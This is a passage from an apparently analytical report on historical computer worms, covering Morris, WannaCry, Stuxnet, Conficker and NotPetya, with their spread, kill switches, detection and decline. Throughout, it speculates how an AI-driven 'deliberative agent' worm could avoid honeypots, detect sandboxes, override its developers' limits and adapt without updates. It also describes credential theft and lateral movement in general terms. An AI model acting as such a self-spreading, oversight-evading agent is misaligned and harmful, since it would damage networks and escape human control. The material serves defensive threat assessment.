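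This rough estimate assumes that one exploit works on every copy of the software and that the attacker already controls every file-sharing machine at the university. Gaining that control might require some noisy scanning. The estimate also counts each address as one machine. Machines that changed addresses may have inflated the count, as they did for Code Red, while machines that shared an address may have lowered it. But even a tenth of the estimate would be more than twice the size of the Code Red outbreak.

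### Detecting slow spread

To detect a contagion worm, Staniford and colleagues suggested application-specific monitors that detect abnormal requests, and programs that check whether files on a machine have changed. File checks work equally well however slowly the worm spreads, but they miss worms that exist only in memory, such as Code Red and Slammer.

Other host monitoring tracks what programs do as they run. A program that receives a packet and then sends out the same data may be passing on a worm. Singh and colleagues consider host monitoring especially useful against slow or stealthy worms, which leave little trace on the network. But it is expensive to install and manage everywhere, and data from one machine cannot show whether an attack is part of a larger outbreak. Weaver and colleagues add that a worm that controls a machine can switch off its protection, so they wanted containment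 in the network.

Decoy machines, or honeypots, have no users, so any connection to one is suspicious, and any unrequested connection from one is strong evidence of a break-in. They can detect an attacker working at any speed, but only if the attacker contacts them. In a hypothetical network of 100 machines, five of them decoys, an attacker choosing targets at random has about an even chance of contacting a decoy within the first 13. A deliberative agent would not choose at random. It might recognize a decoy and avoid it, or choose one because it has an easy flaw. Decoy credentials, which are passwords or keys left for an intruder to find, work similarly because nobody else has a reason to use them.

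An attacker with a real user's password can log in without any failed connections or exploit code. Defenders can still look for unusual logins, such as one from a machine the user has never worked on, but real users do unusual things too. Jung and colleagues criticize an earlier detector because it could flag a legitimate user merely for connecting to a machine that few others use.

Deliberative agents can also produce traffic that defenders can detect. Some copies of the agent that Guan and colleagues tested made their hundreds of model calls per target over the network, and a defender could look for that traffic, particularly on machines that normally run no AI software. An agent that explores an unfamiliar network by trial and error also makes failed connections, and four could be enough for threshold random walk to flag it, even if they are hours apart. Palisade's experiment did not test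 whether defences would detect an agent, because its targets had none.

Segmenting a network, so that machines in one part can reach only a few in another, helps even when nobody has detected the intruder. It reduces the number of hosts that a fast worm or an agent can reach, and an agent that tries to cross a boundary may have to make connections that the firewall blocks and records. An intruder can still spread freely within a segment, so Weaver and colleagues recommended making the segments as small as an organization can afford.

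## Limits in a worm's own code: Morris, WannaCry and Stuxnet

A worm's own code can limit its spread as much as any outside defence. People noticed the Morris worm of 1988 because it filled machines with copies of itself, and WannaCry largely stopped in May 2017 when a researcher registered a domain name that its code looked up. Stuxnet's developers deliberately limited its spread, and nobody reported it until more than two years after its first known version was in circulation.

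### The Morris worm's check for other copies

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It could break in by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing passwords, or using settings that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. It found most of its targets in files and network tables on the machines it had already infected. The US General Accounting Office report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) puts the number of infected computers at up to 6,000, out of just over 60,000 on the internet.

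Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's decision in his criminal appeal. The worm would query each computer for an existing copy and leave it alone if the computer answered yes. But programmers could have protected their machines by making them falsely answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. Operators typically shut a computer down every week or two, which removed the worm. If reinfection had been as rare as Morris expected, these shutdowns would have kept copies from accumulating.

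Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, and Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, studied reconstructions of the code and found a slightly different rule. A new copy checked for an earlier one only after it was already running, by trying to connect to a particular port on its own machine where an earlier copy would be listening. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. One new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check. These copies also never listened for later ones, so nothing in the worm could make them quit, and Spafford calls them "immortal".

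By this rule, seven infections of one machine leave one permanent copy on average. A machine infected seven times between shutdowns would hardly have slowed down. But Seeley reports that one site at the University of Utah received nearly 150 attacks in a day through the mail program alone. If all of them had succeeded on a single machine, they would have left about 21 permanent copies.

Other faults made the crowding worse. A copy that lost the draw kept running until it had tried the most obvious passwords for every user and some words from a built-in list. New copies had no record of which machines their predecessors had infected, so they kept attacking the machine they had come from. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that when several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of each other, none found a listener, all tried to become one, and those that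 failed became permanent. The exchange of numbers could also time out on a slow machine, with the same result, so overload created more permanent copies, which added to the overload.

The worm infected the main computer of Utah's computer science department at 20:49 Pacific time. The machine's load average, a measure of how many jobs are waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. According to Seeley's log, it was 5 at 21:21 and 16 at 22:01. At 22:06 the machine reached its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the copies at 22:20, but by 22:41 reinfection had pushed the load to 27. The administrator then shut the machine down, but after it restarted, the load reached 37 at 23:21.

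Morris tried to hide the worm, which took the name of an ordinary command interpreter, deleted its files from disk and disguised the text in its code. None of this helped once machines slowed to a halt. Eichin and Rochlis consider the faults in the duplicate check critical to the worm's failure. Researchers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within 12 hours of the worm's discovery and had fixes for all the flaws that evening. According to GAO, most sites had removed the worm after two days.

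Morris could not recall the worm. Early on 3 November a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the message arrived almost two days late. Seeley notes that a mail gateway on the message's route had shut down because of the worm.

A program able to reason could have noticed this fault from the overloaded machines, counted the other copies and shut down all but one. Dropping the one-in-seven exception alone would not have worked, because administrators could then have kept the worm out with a fake listener, so the program would have needed a way to tell a real copy from an imitation. It might also have mistaken an unrelated program for another copy, or two copies might each have quit to make room for the other.

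A deliberative agent would have more reason than the Morris worm to avoid duplicates, because a machine that can run one copy of a large model may not be able to run two. It would also have more time to correct a fault that let duplicates through. Reinfections come from the same attacks as new infections, so when a worm spreads slowly, duplicates also build up slowly.

The worm could also have had more potential hosts. It carried code only for Sun-3 and VAX computers running Berkeley's version of Unix, and Spafford notes that some sites, such as Ohio State University, escaped because they had neither. One of its attacks worked only on the VAX, although the Sun-3 had the same flaw. Spafford asked three Purdue graduate students to adapt the attack to the Sun-3, and they needed less than three hours. An agent that writes its own attacks might have made this change after its release.

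### WannaCry and the unregistered domain

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. It spread without anyone's help through a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The exploit for this flaw, EternalBlue, came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April 2017, and Microsoft had already released a patch. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* dates the outbreak from 07:44 to 15:03 UTC on 12 May, a little over seven hours.

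The security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry without knowing it. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is Hutchins's own account, published under the online name MalwareTech. Hutchins ran a sample of the worm on a test machine that afternoon, saw it look up a domain that nobody had registered, and registered it. This was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. Security researchers often point these domains at their own servers to see how many infected machines connect, a practice called sinkholing.

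More than two hours after the worm had stopped, Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the code would switch to other domains. The colleague wrongly concluded that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Another researcher, Darien Huss, reported that the registration had stopped the worm. Hutchins settled the question by running the sample twice. The code tried to connect to the domain and quit if it succeeded, so it did nothing when the domain was reachable and encrypted the test machine when Hutchins blocked the connection.

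Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. One theory is that its creators wanted a way to stop the worm if it spread out of control. Hutchins thought it was a badly designed test for sandboxes, the isolated systems in which researchers run malicious software. Some sandboxes answer every lookup, even for nonexistent domains, so a program could treat a reply as a sign that it was being studied. The Necurs trojan looked up five random domains and quit if all of them returned the same address. WannaCry always looked up the same domain, so registering it made every copy with an internet connection behave as if it were in a sandbox.

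Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither theory satisfactory. Researchers often register the domains that malware contacts, so someone was bound to register this one quickly, and there were better ways to stop a worm or detect a sandbox. Incompetence or haste would explain the choice, but there is so far no direct evidence of either.

### Infections before and after the kill switch

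Hutchins's employer, the security company Kryptos Logic, ran the server the domain pointed to. The company told US lawmakers that one to two million systems may have been affected before the registration. Nobody had counted infections during those seven hours, so it based this estimate on the rate of connections afterwards. Later figures come from the server.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
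|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2017, before registration | 1 to 2 million | Systems affected (estimate) |
| First two weeks | 16 million | Averted ransoms |
| First month or so | 60 million | Blocked attempts |
| To December 2017 | about 900 million | Blocked attempts |
| One month in 2019 | about 60 million | Blocked attempts |

The two-week figure appears in Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), which stresses that an "averted" infection was still a successful break-in. The worm had entered the machine and started to run before it quit. Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported* says Kryptos Logic estimated that the first month's 60 million attempts involved 10 to 15 million systems, or four to six attempts each. A copy that quit left the flaw open, so another copy could break into the same machine the next day.

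Kryptos Logic's year-end review, *WannaCry* (2017), says the worm was still spreading and gaining ground month after month. The totals imply about 140 million blocked attempts a month in the second half of 2017. By 2019, according to Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*, the monthly figure had fallen by more than half, to about 60 million.

These attempts came from copies that were still running, and the growth model offers a possible explanation for their survival. If a share q of the machines the worm breaks into cannot reach the domain, only those machines go on to infect others, and the growth rate falls from K to qK. With q at 1 percent, a worm that had doubled every 10 minutes would double about every 17 hours. It would still grow wherever qK was higher than the removal rate. These machines were probably concentrated in certain places. On an office network that blocked outside connections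 to unfamiliar sites, q would be close to 1, and the worm could spread almost as fast as before.

People also had to keep the kill switch working. Pixel Envy says the operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, tried to knock the domain offline with junk traffic. Police in France seized two of the servers because they thought the domain was helping the worm to spread. If the domain had gone offline, copies that arrived on new machines would have started encrypting and spreading again.

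### Variants without the original check

Hutchins warned on 13 May that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. On 15 May Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a variant that looked up a different domain. Check Point registered that domain too, and soon received about one connection a second. *WannaCry Aftershock*, a blog post by the security company Xcitium, says that samples found on 14 May had changed or removed the domain, and that a variant with no kill switch had been spreading quietly since 12 May.

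None of these variants caused a second outbreak like the first. Xcitium credits fast patching as well as the kill switch. Microsoft released a patch even for Windows XP and Server 2003, which it no longer supported, and owners who had just seen hospitals lose their computers had good reason to install it. By the time a version without the kill switch appeared, the number of vulnerable computers was probably falling quickly.

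*WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's report for the security company Sophos, nevertheless found the worm still affecting thousands of computers more than two years later. The report also raises the idea that the worm had become an "unwanted vaccine". A damaged copy that spreads but cannot encrypt files might protect a machine if more harmful copies leave already infected machines alone.

### Could WannaCry have found its own kill switch?

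A language model that reviewed the code before release might well have objected to the domain, since researchers were widely known to register such names. Knudsen, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, thinks the result could have been much worse if the developers had considered how others would analyse their code. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, make a similar point about modest changes to the code, and judge that developing an exploit like EternalBlue is much harder than the rest of making a worm. Checking the finished program for a mistake like this would be one of the easier parts.

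The limit would have been harder to notice after release. The check came first, so a copy that reached the domain quit before it could examine anything, while a copy that could not reach it ran normally and had no sign of a problem. An agent that kept in touch with its descendants might have noticed that they had stopped responding, but patches, firewalls and administrators would have the same effect. To identify the cause, it would have had to run an experiment like Hutchins's, with and without the connection to the domain. People worked this out in 2017, but they could change the check only in new versions, not in the copies already running.

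An agent could also make a similar mistake when it tries to work out whether it is in a sandbox. It may sometimes take a real network for a test and quit, or take a test for a real network and show researchers how it works. Copies that run the same model are likely to misread the same clues in the same way. If defenders found a clue that made the model quit, they could put it on many machines, where it would work like the registered domain. It would probably be less reliable than the domain, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation on different runs, so some copies might carry on.

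### Stuxnet's deliberate limits

Stuxnet was built to sabotage equipment at a particular kind of plant. The equipment ran on programmable logic controllers, small computers that operate industrial machinery. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes how the worm searched for a specific arrangement of Siemens controllers, changed their code and hid the changes from the operators. Symantec's later report *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, identifies the target of an early version as the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. On any other machine, the worm copied itself but left industrial equipment alone.

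The computers that engineers use to program such controllers are often not connected to the internet or even to the plant's own network. To reach them, Stuxnet traveled on removable drives and inside the project files of Step 7, Siemens's programming software. It also spread between computers on a local network by several routes, including shared folders and a flaw in Windows's printing service. It did not scan the internet at large.

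Stuxnet's code limited this spread in several ways. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself from the drive after infecting a third computer. The worm was also programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. In the chains of infection that Symantec reconstructed from samples, each computer usually appeared to infect only one other. The limit on USB drives partly explains this, but Symantec thinks the main reason is that it recovered only a small share of all copies.

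A worm limited to three computers per drive can still spread widely, because each infection can lead to more than one other. If one drive infected three computers, and each of those infected a fresh drive that infected three more, the eleventh round would produce about 177,000 new infections. The worm also spread over local networks, where the drive limit did not apply.

### How Stuxnet escaped and was found

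Each copy of Stuxnet contained a record of the computers it had infected and when. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. If each infection had led to an average of 0.9 others, the ten starting points would have produced about 100 infections in total, but they produced at least 120 times as many.

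The infected computers belonged to 1,800 different network domains, so the worm had clearly spread beyond the original organizations. Symantec concludes that it spread through their partners. Companies that work together exchange files and drives, and sometimes connect their networks. The worm reached the partners by the same means it needed to reach computers without a network connection. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach their target.

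By 29 September 2010, about 100,000 computers had contacted Stuxnet's control servers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. This is a minimum for the number infected, because it leaves out infected computers that could not reach the servers. From 22 August, no new infections appeared from Iran, which Symantec attributes to blocked connections to the servers rather than a real fall in infections.

The security company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. At least four versions were circulating by then, and they differed in how freely they spread.

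| Version | First known date | Spread | Time until the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | November 2007 | Step 7 project files only | about 31 months |
| June 2009 | 23 June 2009 | Local networks and drives | about 12 months |
| March 2010 | 23 March 2010 | Also a flaw in Windows shortcuts | about 12 weeks |
| April 2010 | 26 April 2010 | Almost the same as March | about 7 weeks |

A newer version always has less time to stay hidden, so the last column alone is weak evidence. But VirusBlokAda's sample was one of the 2010 versions, which had the most ways to spread, because it used the shortcut flaw and the June 2009 version did not. The March 2010 version accounts for 69 percent of the infections Symantec traced. The June 2009 version had circulated for nine months before the March version appeared without attracting public notice, although Symantec recovered few samples of it and may underestimate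 its reach.

Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw 46 days after the report and the printing flaw in September. Symantec expected infections to fall as people installed the patches, but thought the worm would persist on unpatched machines.

### Would a reasoning program have kept these limits?

Stuxnet's developers chose its limits, so a program that removed those limits would have been working against its developers. An agent told to infect as many computers as possible might have dropped the limit of three computers per drive and probably been discovered sooner. An agent told to stay hidden might have added restrictions, such as spreading no further when names and documents on a computer showed that it had reached a partner company. Stuxnet recorded each computer's domain but still copied itself to the partners.

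The risk is that the agent would misjudge where it was. Stuxnet compared the equipment it found with a fixed description, so the same equipment would always give the same result. An agent that judged from context could mistake a similar plant for the target, or call off the attack at the real target because of misleading labels on documents. A limit written as an instruction to a model is also less certain to hold than a counter in code, because each copy has to interpret the instruction again.

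Symantec points out that the computer that programmed the controllers was unlikely to have an outside connection, so the worm itself had to contain everything needed for the sabotage. An agent that calls a remote model could not have worked there. One that carried its own model would have needed many gigabytes of drive space and a computer powerful enough to run it.

People did the reasoning for Stuxnet between releases. They changed how it spread and targeted some of the same organizations again with new versions. One organization received the worm in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. Symantec found that versions first infected a target an average of 19 days after they were built, so this deliberation was slow, but no infected computer had to run an AI model.

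### A long life without reasoning

Stuxnet 0.5 had the fewest ways to spread and stayed hidden the longest. It spread only when engineers opened infected project files, much like the contagion worm that Staniford and colleagues had imagined. McDonald and colleagues date it to November 2007 at the latest, but Symantec's dossier of February 2011 still dated the earliest known sample to June 2009. Stuxnet 0.5 therefore went unrecognized for more than three years, including eight months when researchers were already studying later versions.

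This does not show how long its population lasted, because nobody counted the computers it infected. Its developers also added faster routes in 2009, perhaps because project files alone had not spread it far enough. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) describes a related program, made to gather information, that did not copy itself and reached only a limited number of organizations. A program can stay inconspicuous this way, but someone has to direct each new infection, so it is not a worm by the definition used here.

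WannaCry's kill switch may have prolonged the worm's life for a similar reason. Before 15:03 UTC on 12 May, a victim found encrypted files and a ransom demand. Afterwards, the worm could enter a computer and quit without the owner noticing. Owners of machines infected with Code Red had been slow to patch until they could see the worm in their own networks, and many owners now saw no sign of WannaCry. Their computers stayed vulnerable, and copies of the worm that could not reach the kill-switch domain kept finding them.

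## Conficker: several routes of spread, remote updates and a long life

Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and still infected millions of computers. Its author or authors released new versions until April 2009, adding ways to break into machines and send them new code. Defenders blocked the main update channel, and no further version appeared. But the number of infected machines kept rising until late 2010, and nearly a million were still infected in 2014.

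### From one flaw to several routes

Microsoft released the patch on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule, because attack code already existed. Hackers in China had reportedly been selling the code since September for $37.80 (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, SRI International, 2009).

Version A relied on this flaw alone. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives hourly counts of infected computers that probed the addresses SRI monitored. For most of 20 November the count was about 3,000, only slightly more than the usual traffic from older worms. It began to rise at 6 p.m. and reached 115,000 by 9 the next morning. The count doubled about every 2.9 hours on average. Conficker infections must have doubled faster, since they accounted for little of the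 starting figure.

Version A soon ran short of targets. By early 2009 SRI was seeing it from a steady 500,000 or so addresses a day. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012) say in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 12* that version A was not very successful because so many computers already had the patch.

Version B, which appeared on 29 December, added two routes that the patch did not close. It tried about 240 common passwords on other computers' shared folders and copied itself to USB drives, which could infect the next computer someone plugged them into. SRI saw two to three times as many addresses a day with version B as with version A. Scanning also began to rise and fall with the time of day, which Porras and colleagues attribute to routes that depended on people, such as USB drives.

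The USB route also undid people's attempts to remove the worm. Some owners saved their files to a USB drive, cleaned the computer and then reinfected it by plugging the drive back in. A company could reinfect its whole network in the same way.

The table uses SRI's names for the versions. Microsoft calls B++ "C" and C "D".

| Version | First seen | Ways into new machines | Ways to receive new code |
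|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Windows flaw | 250 domains a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Windows flaw, weak passwords, USB drives | A different 250 domains a day |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Same as B | Also direct delivery from any internet address |
| C | Around 4 March 2009 | None listed | 500 out of 50,000 domains a day, and other infected machines |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Windows flaw | Other infected machines |

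### Domain generation

To update a worm, its author needs an address where infected machines can fetch new code. Defenders can easily block a fixed address, so Conficker calculated new ones every day. Each copy read the date from a popular website, used it as the seed for a random-number generator, and turned the output into 250 domain names. Every copy therefore produced the same list, which it tried every two or three hours. A shared seed had slowed the first version of Code Red by accident, but Conficker's author used one deliberately. The author could calculate any day's list in advance and had to register only one of its names, while defenders had to secure all 250.

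Researchers soon worked out the method and could calculate the lists too. SRI registered some of the domains and counted the machines that connected. It could not send those machines commands, because each copy ran only files with the author's digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. This blocked rival criminals and anyone who might have wanted to send out a removal program.

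Registering WannaCry's domain made each copy that reached it quit, but a copy of Conficker that reached a defender's server received no update and kept searching for machines to infect.

### Blocking the domains

In late January 2009 Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run domain registries began to organise what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, waived its registration fees. China's registry agreed to block the Conficker domains ending in .cn. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every domain Conficker was due to use over the next ten days.

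Version C made this much harder. It generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to contact the registries before the new lists came into use on 1 April. The group also had to check whether any of the listed names belonged to real websites. One name for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected the address so that millions of infected machines would not overload its site.

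The group missed domains on 10 and 17 March (the Rendon Group's report counts two missed domains in one place and three in another), and more machines moved from the older versions to C. Altogether, nearly a million machines made the change. But the group blocked all of version C's domains on 1 April, and there was no update that day.

The larger list made it harder for the author to reach the worm's copies. Each copy tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single registered domain would have reached about 1 percent of the copies in that time. To reach 99 percent in a day, the author would have needed about 460 domains. With version A or B, one domain was enough to reach almost every copy that was online.

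### Updates from machine to machine

Version C could also receive updates without using domains. SRI's *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009) describes how infected machines scanned for each other and passed on new code. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 domains were a decoy to keep them busy while the worm updated itself through this peer-to-peer network.

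A week after 1 April, the worm's author used the peer-to-peer network to send out version E, which installed a program for sending spam and another that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought the fake software. Version E deleted itself on 3 May but left the network in place, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*. The author is not known to have updated the worm again.

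Members of the Working Group were not sure they had forced the author to stop. Several thought a determined author would have found a gap in their blocking, and some suggested that publicity had been the real deterrent. The peer-to-peer network remained available in any case. Such networks can last a long time, but they can be disrupted. Arghire (2026), in *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted*, reports that an international police operation broke up the Sality network after 23 years, partly by tampering with the lists that its machines used to find each other.

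### Adaptation by people

Conficker adapted to its surroundings only when its author released a new version. Four more versions followed version A, at intervals of 38, 49, 16 and 34 days.

Several of the changes responded to defenders' actions. Version A downloaded a database of internet address locations, and it spread less effectively after the database's owner moved the file, so version B carried its own copy. B++ appeared four days after the Working Group's announcement and could receive new code without using the domains that the group was blocking. It was a small revision that changed 3 of version B's 297 subroutines and added about 39. Version C then multiplied the number of domains by 200.

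This was fast work for a person, but infected machines that missed an update went on running the old code. A deliberative agent could change its method on the machine where the old method had failed, without waiting for its author or needing an update channel that defenders could block. But an agent on one machine would see far less than Conficker's author, who could study the worm's progress around the world and read what defenders published about it.

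### Measuring the decline

Machines infected with Conficker kept contacting the defenders' servers, which recorded them for years. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to track the number of infected machines in 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Because the worm's author had abandoned it early in that period, the researchers expected the figures to reflect mainly what owners and internet providers did.

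As with Code Red, changing addresses made infected machines hard to count. In six weeks at the end of 2014 the servers recorded 12 million addresses, although only about a million machines were still infected. The problem was worse in Germany, where a customer's address typically changed every day, than in the Netherlands, where it could stay the same for months. The researchers therefore used the average number of addresses per hour. This average leaves out machines that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of growth and decline. To compare peaks, they divided each country's figure by its number of broadband subscribers.

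They fitted a curve in two parts. The first was the logistic curve of the standard growth model. After the peak they used

bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P)),

where H is the height of the peak, t_P is its date and γ is the share of the infected population that disappears each week. They rejected a common epidemic model partly because it assumes that nobody catches the infection twice, and companies had great trouble with reinfection. Their own curve fitted every country well.

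Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, two years after the worm appeared and about 20 months after its last version. The median decay rate (γ) was 0.009, or about 0.9 percent a week. At that rate, the number of infected machines falls by 37 percent a year and halves in 77 weeks. The yearly decline ranged from about 23 percent in the slowest countries to more than 50 percent in the fastest. These are net figures, because the worm was still infecting machines while owners cleaned or replaced others.

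### National clean-up programmes

Several governments and internet industries had set up centres to help people clean infected computers. The centres collected the addresses of infected machines and passed them to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. Germany's centre also offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programmes too, and Finland had run a similar scheme since 2005.

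Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker declined no faster in countries with these programmes than in countries without them. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they measured more than half the time (p = 0.54). Only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

The centres worked mainly through home internet providers, and the researchers found that most infected machines were on those providers' networks. In 2010 these networks had between 64 and 89 percent of infections in the countries with programmes. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed on the Conficker data, but the providers may have done little with it because the worm no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored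 repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

Leaving the machines infected was risky even without any further action by Conficker's author. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat in 2014, also appeared in the Conficker records, though this figure is uncertain because addresses change and are shared. Someone can also revive an old worm. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes new malware spreading through a worm whose servers police had seized in 2019.

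### Later counts

Nearly seven years after Conficker appeared, the internet data company DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still contacting the defenders' servers. If a population of one million in 2014 had continued to shrink by 37 percent a year, about 250,000 machines would have remained in 2017 and about 4,000 in 2026. The true numbers were probably higher, because the countries with the slowest decline would make up a growing share of the remaining infections.

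Security companies published much larger figures. Trend Micro was still counting more than a million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop. Such totals can include the same computer many times. Microsoft (2012) announced 220 million detections in two and a half years, but counted only 1.7 million affected computers in the last quarter of 2011. If about that many computers had been affected every quarter, each would have produced an average of about 13 detections a quarter. The 1.7 million also included computers where Microsoft's software had blocked the worm.

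Some well-run networks got rid of Conficker almost completely. In February 2014 Jisc, which runs the British academic network, switched off its own Conficker monitoring because it produced only a handful of alerts a day. According to CircleID's *What Are the Internet Domains Connected to the Conficker Botnet?* (2021), the worm was no longer among the world's top threats by August 2021, but banks, utilities and industrial plants running old versions of Windows might still be vulnerable.

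### Why Conficker lasted

Conficker may have lasted so long because of its extra routes of spread, its author's updates, or owners who never cleaned their machines. Updates are the weakest explanation, because the infected population grew for 20 months after the last update and took years to decline.

Version C had the most advanced update system and the strongest defences against removal, but the Rendon Group's table of versions lists no way for it to break into clean machines. The number of addresses infected with C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. Versions A and B, which had received no updates, levelled off at about six million addresses. The comparison is imperfect because some countries had lost interest in blocking version C's domains, and the defenders' servers may have detected fewer of its copies. Still, the versions that could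 infect new machines held their numbers better than C, even without updates.

Updates mattered indirectly, because the author added the extra routes in version B. The evidence for the routes themselves is stronger. Version B reached far more machines than version A and could infect patched computers. Silicon Republic's *92pc of Conficker infections down to stolen passwords* (2012) reports that Microsoft examined three weeks of data from its security software and attributed 92 percent of infections to weak or stolen passwords and 8 percent to the Windows flaw. Microsoft (2012) investigated because Conficker was still a leading threat to businesses years after its last new version.

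The 92 percent figure probably overstates the role of passwords in the whole population. People who run Microsoft's security software are more likely than others to have installed its patches, so the worm would rarely have been able to exploit the flaw on their machines. Microsoft also focused mainly on businesses, whereas most of the addresses that Asghari and colleagues recorded belonged to home internet providers.

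Owners' neglect best explains Conficker's slow decline. Most infected machines ran Windows XP or Vista, and in many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than those systems did. The owners of infected machines therefore seem to have been less likely than other users to upgrade or replace their computers. Countries with more unlicensed software also had much higher peaks of infection, even after the researchers allowed for the number of XP and Vista users and each country's level of computer development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, which would have delivered the patch and Microsoft's removal tool. Conficker made neglect more likely by disabling updates and by using so little of a computer's capacity that few owners noticed it.

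The worm's routes of spread are hard to separate completely from owners' neglect, because a weak password is both a way in and something an owner has failed to fix. Both were probably necessary for Conficker's long life, since the number of infected machines could not have grown until 2010 without new infections and would not have taken years to shrink if owners had cleaned them promptly.

A deliberative agent could use more routes than Conficker, whose password list was fixed and became public. An organisation could close that route by banning the 240 passwords, but an agent could then look for another weakness. Conficker gives less support to the idea that an agent would last longer because it keeps changing, since most of the worm's life came after it had stopped changing. An agent might also benefit less from neglected machines. Conficker could run unnoticed on an old home computer for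 years, but a large language model would use much of the machine's capacity, which gives the owner more reason to investigate.

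## NotPetya and Shai-Hulud: spreading with stolen credentials

A credential is what a person or program uses to get into a machine or account, such as a password, a key or an access token (a string of characters that lets a program act for an account without its password). Conficker could only guess passwords from a fixed list. NotPetya, a Windows worm from June 2017, and Shai-Hulud, which has spread through JavaScript software since September 2025, collected working credentials from the machines they infected and used them to reach others. A worm can use a stolen credential to get into a machine that has no software flaw, so patching the machine does not keep the worm out.

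### NotPetya

Attackers launched NotPetya by taking over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and using it to deliver the worm to companies that filed taxes in Ukraine. The security company Carbon Black named M.E.Doc as the apparent source and the shipping company Maersk as one of the victims. Microsoft (2017) reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered the worm on 27 June, and that it then appeared in 64 other countries. The Ukrainian figure may include machines on which Microsoft's software blocked the worm.

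Windows keeps the credentials of logged-in users in memory. NotPetya extracted them with a modified version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, according to Y-Security's *S0368 NotPetya*. It found other machines partly by reading the local network's address records. It logged in to them with the stolen credentials and started a copy of itself using PsExec and WMI, which administrators use to run programs on remote machines.

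NotPetya also carried EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier, and a second exploit for Windows file sharing. Microsoft found that NotPetya tried these exploits only if its other methods had failed. One unpatched machine could still let the worm spread through a whole network, because an administrator's password stolen from its memory would also work on patched machines. The worm could also spread this way without any exploit. Ryan O'Leary of WhiteHat Security gave the example of an administrator's infected laptop, from which the worm could log in to fully patched servers (Help Net Security's *NotPetya outbreak*).

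Companies could not easily block this route. Microsoft pointed out that disabling WMI or a similar tool does not stop an attacker with the right credentials, because administrators need at least one way to run programs remotely and the attacker can use it too.

Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that NotPetya brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and infected part of a transport hub's network in 16 seconds. He traced Maersk's infection to a single computer in Odesa that ran M.E.Doc. The worm wiped almost all of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that check logins, of which there were about 150. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and the company used it to rebuild the rest. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The company estimated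 its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, but this figure is hard to check. The losses Greenberg lists for six large companies, including Maersk, add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total has no published breakdown.

NotPetya scheduled a restart for an hour after it infected a machine, and after that the machine usually could not start Windows or spread the worm. Each copy therefore had about an hour to infect others, which was ample inside a company network, but the restarts destroyed the worm's population within hours. Stolen credentials let NotPetya infect many more machines but did not make its copies last longer.

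### How Shai-Hulud spreads

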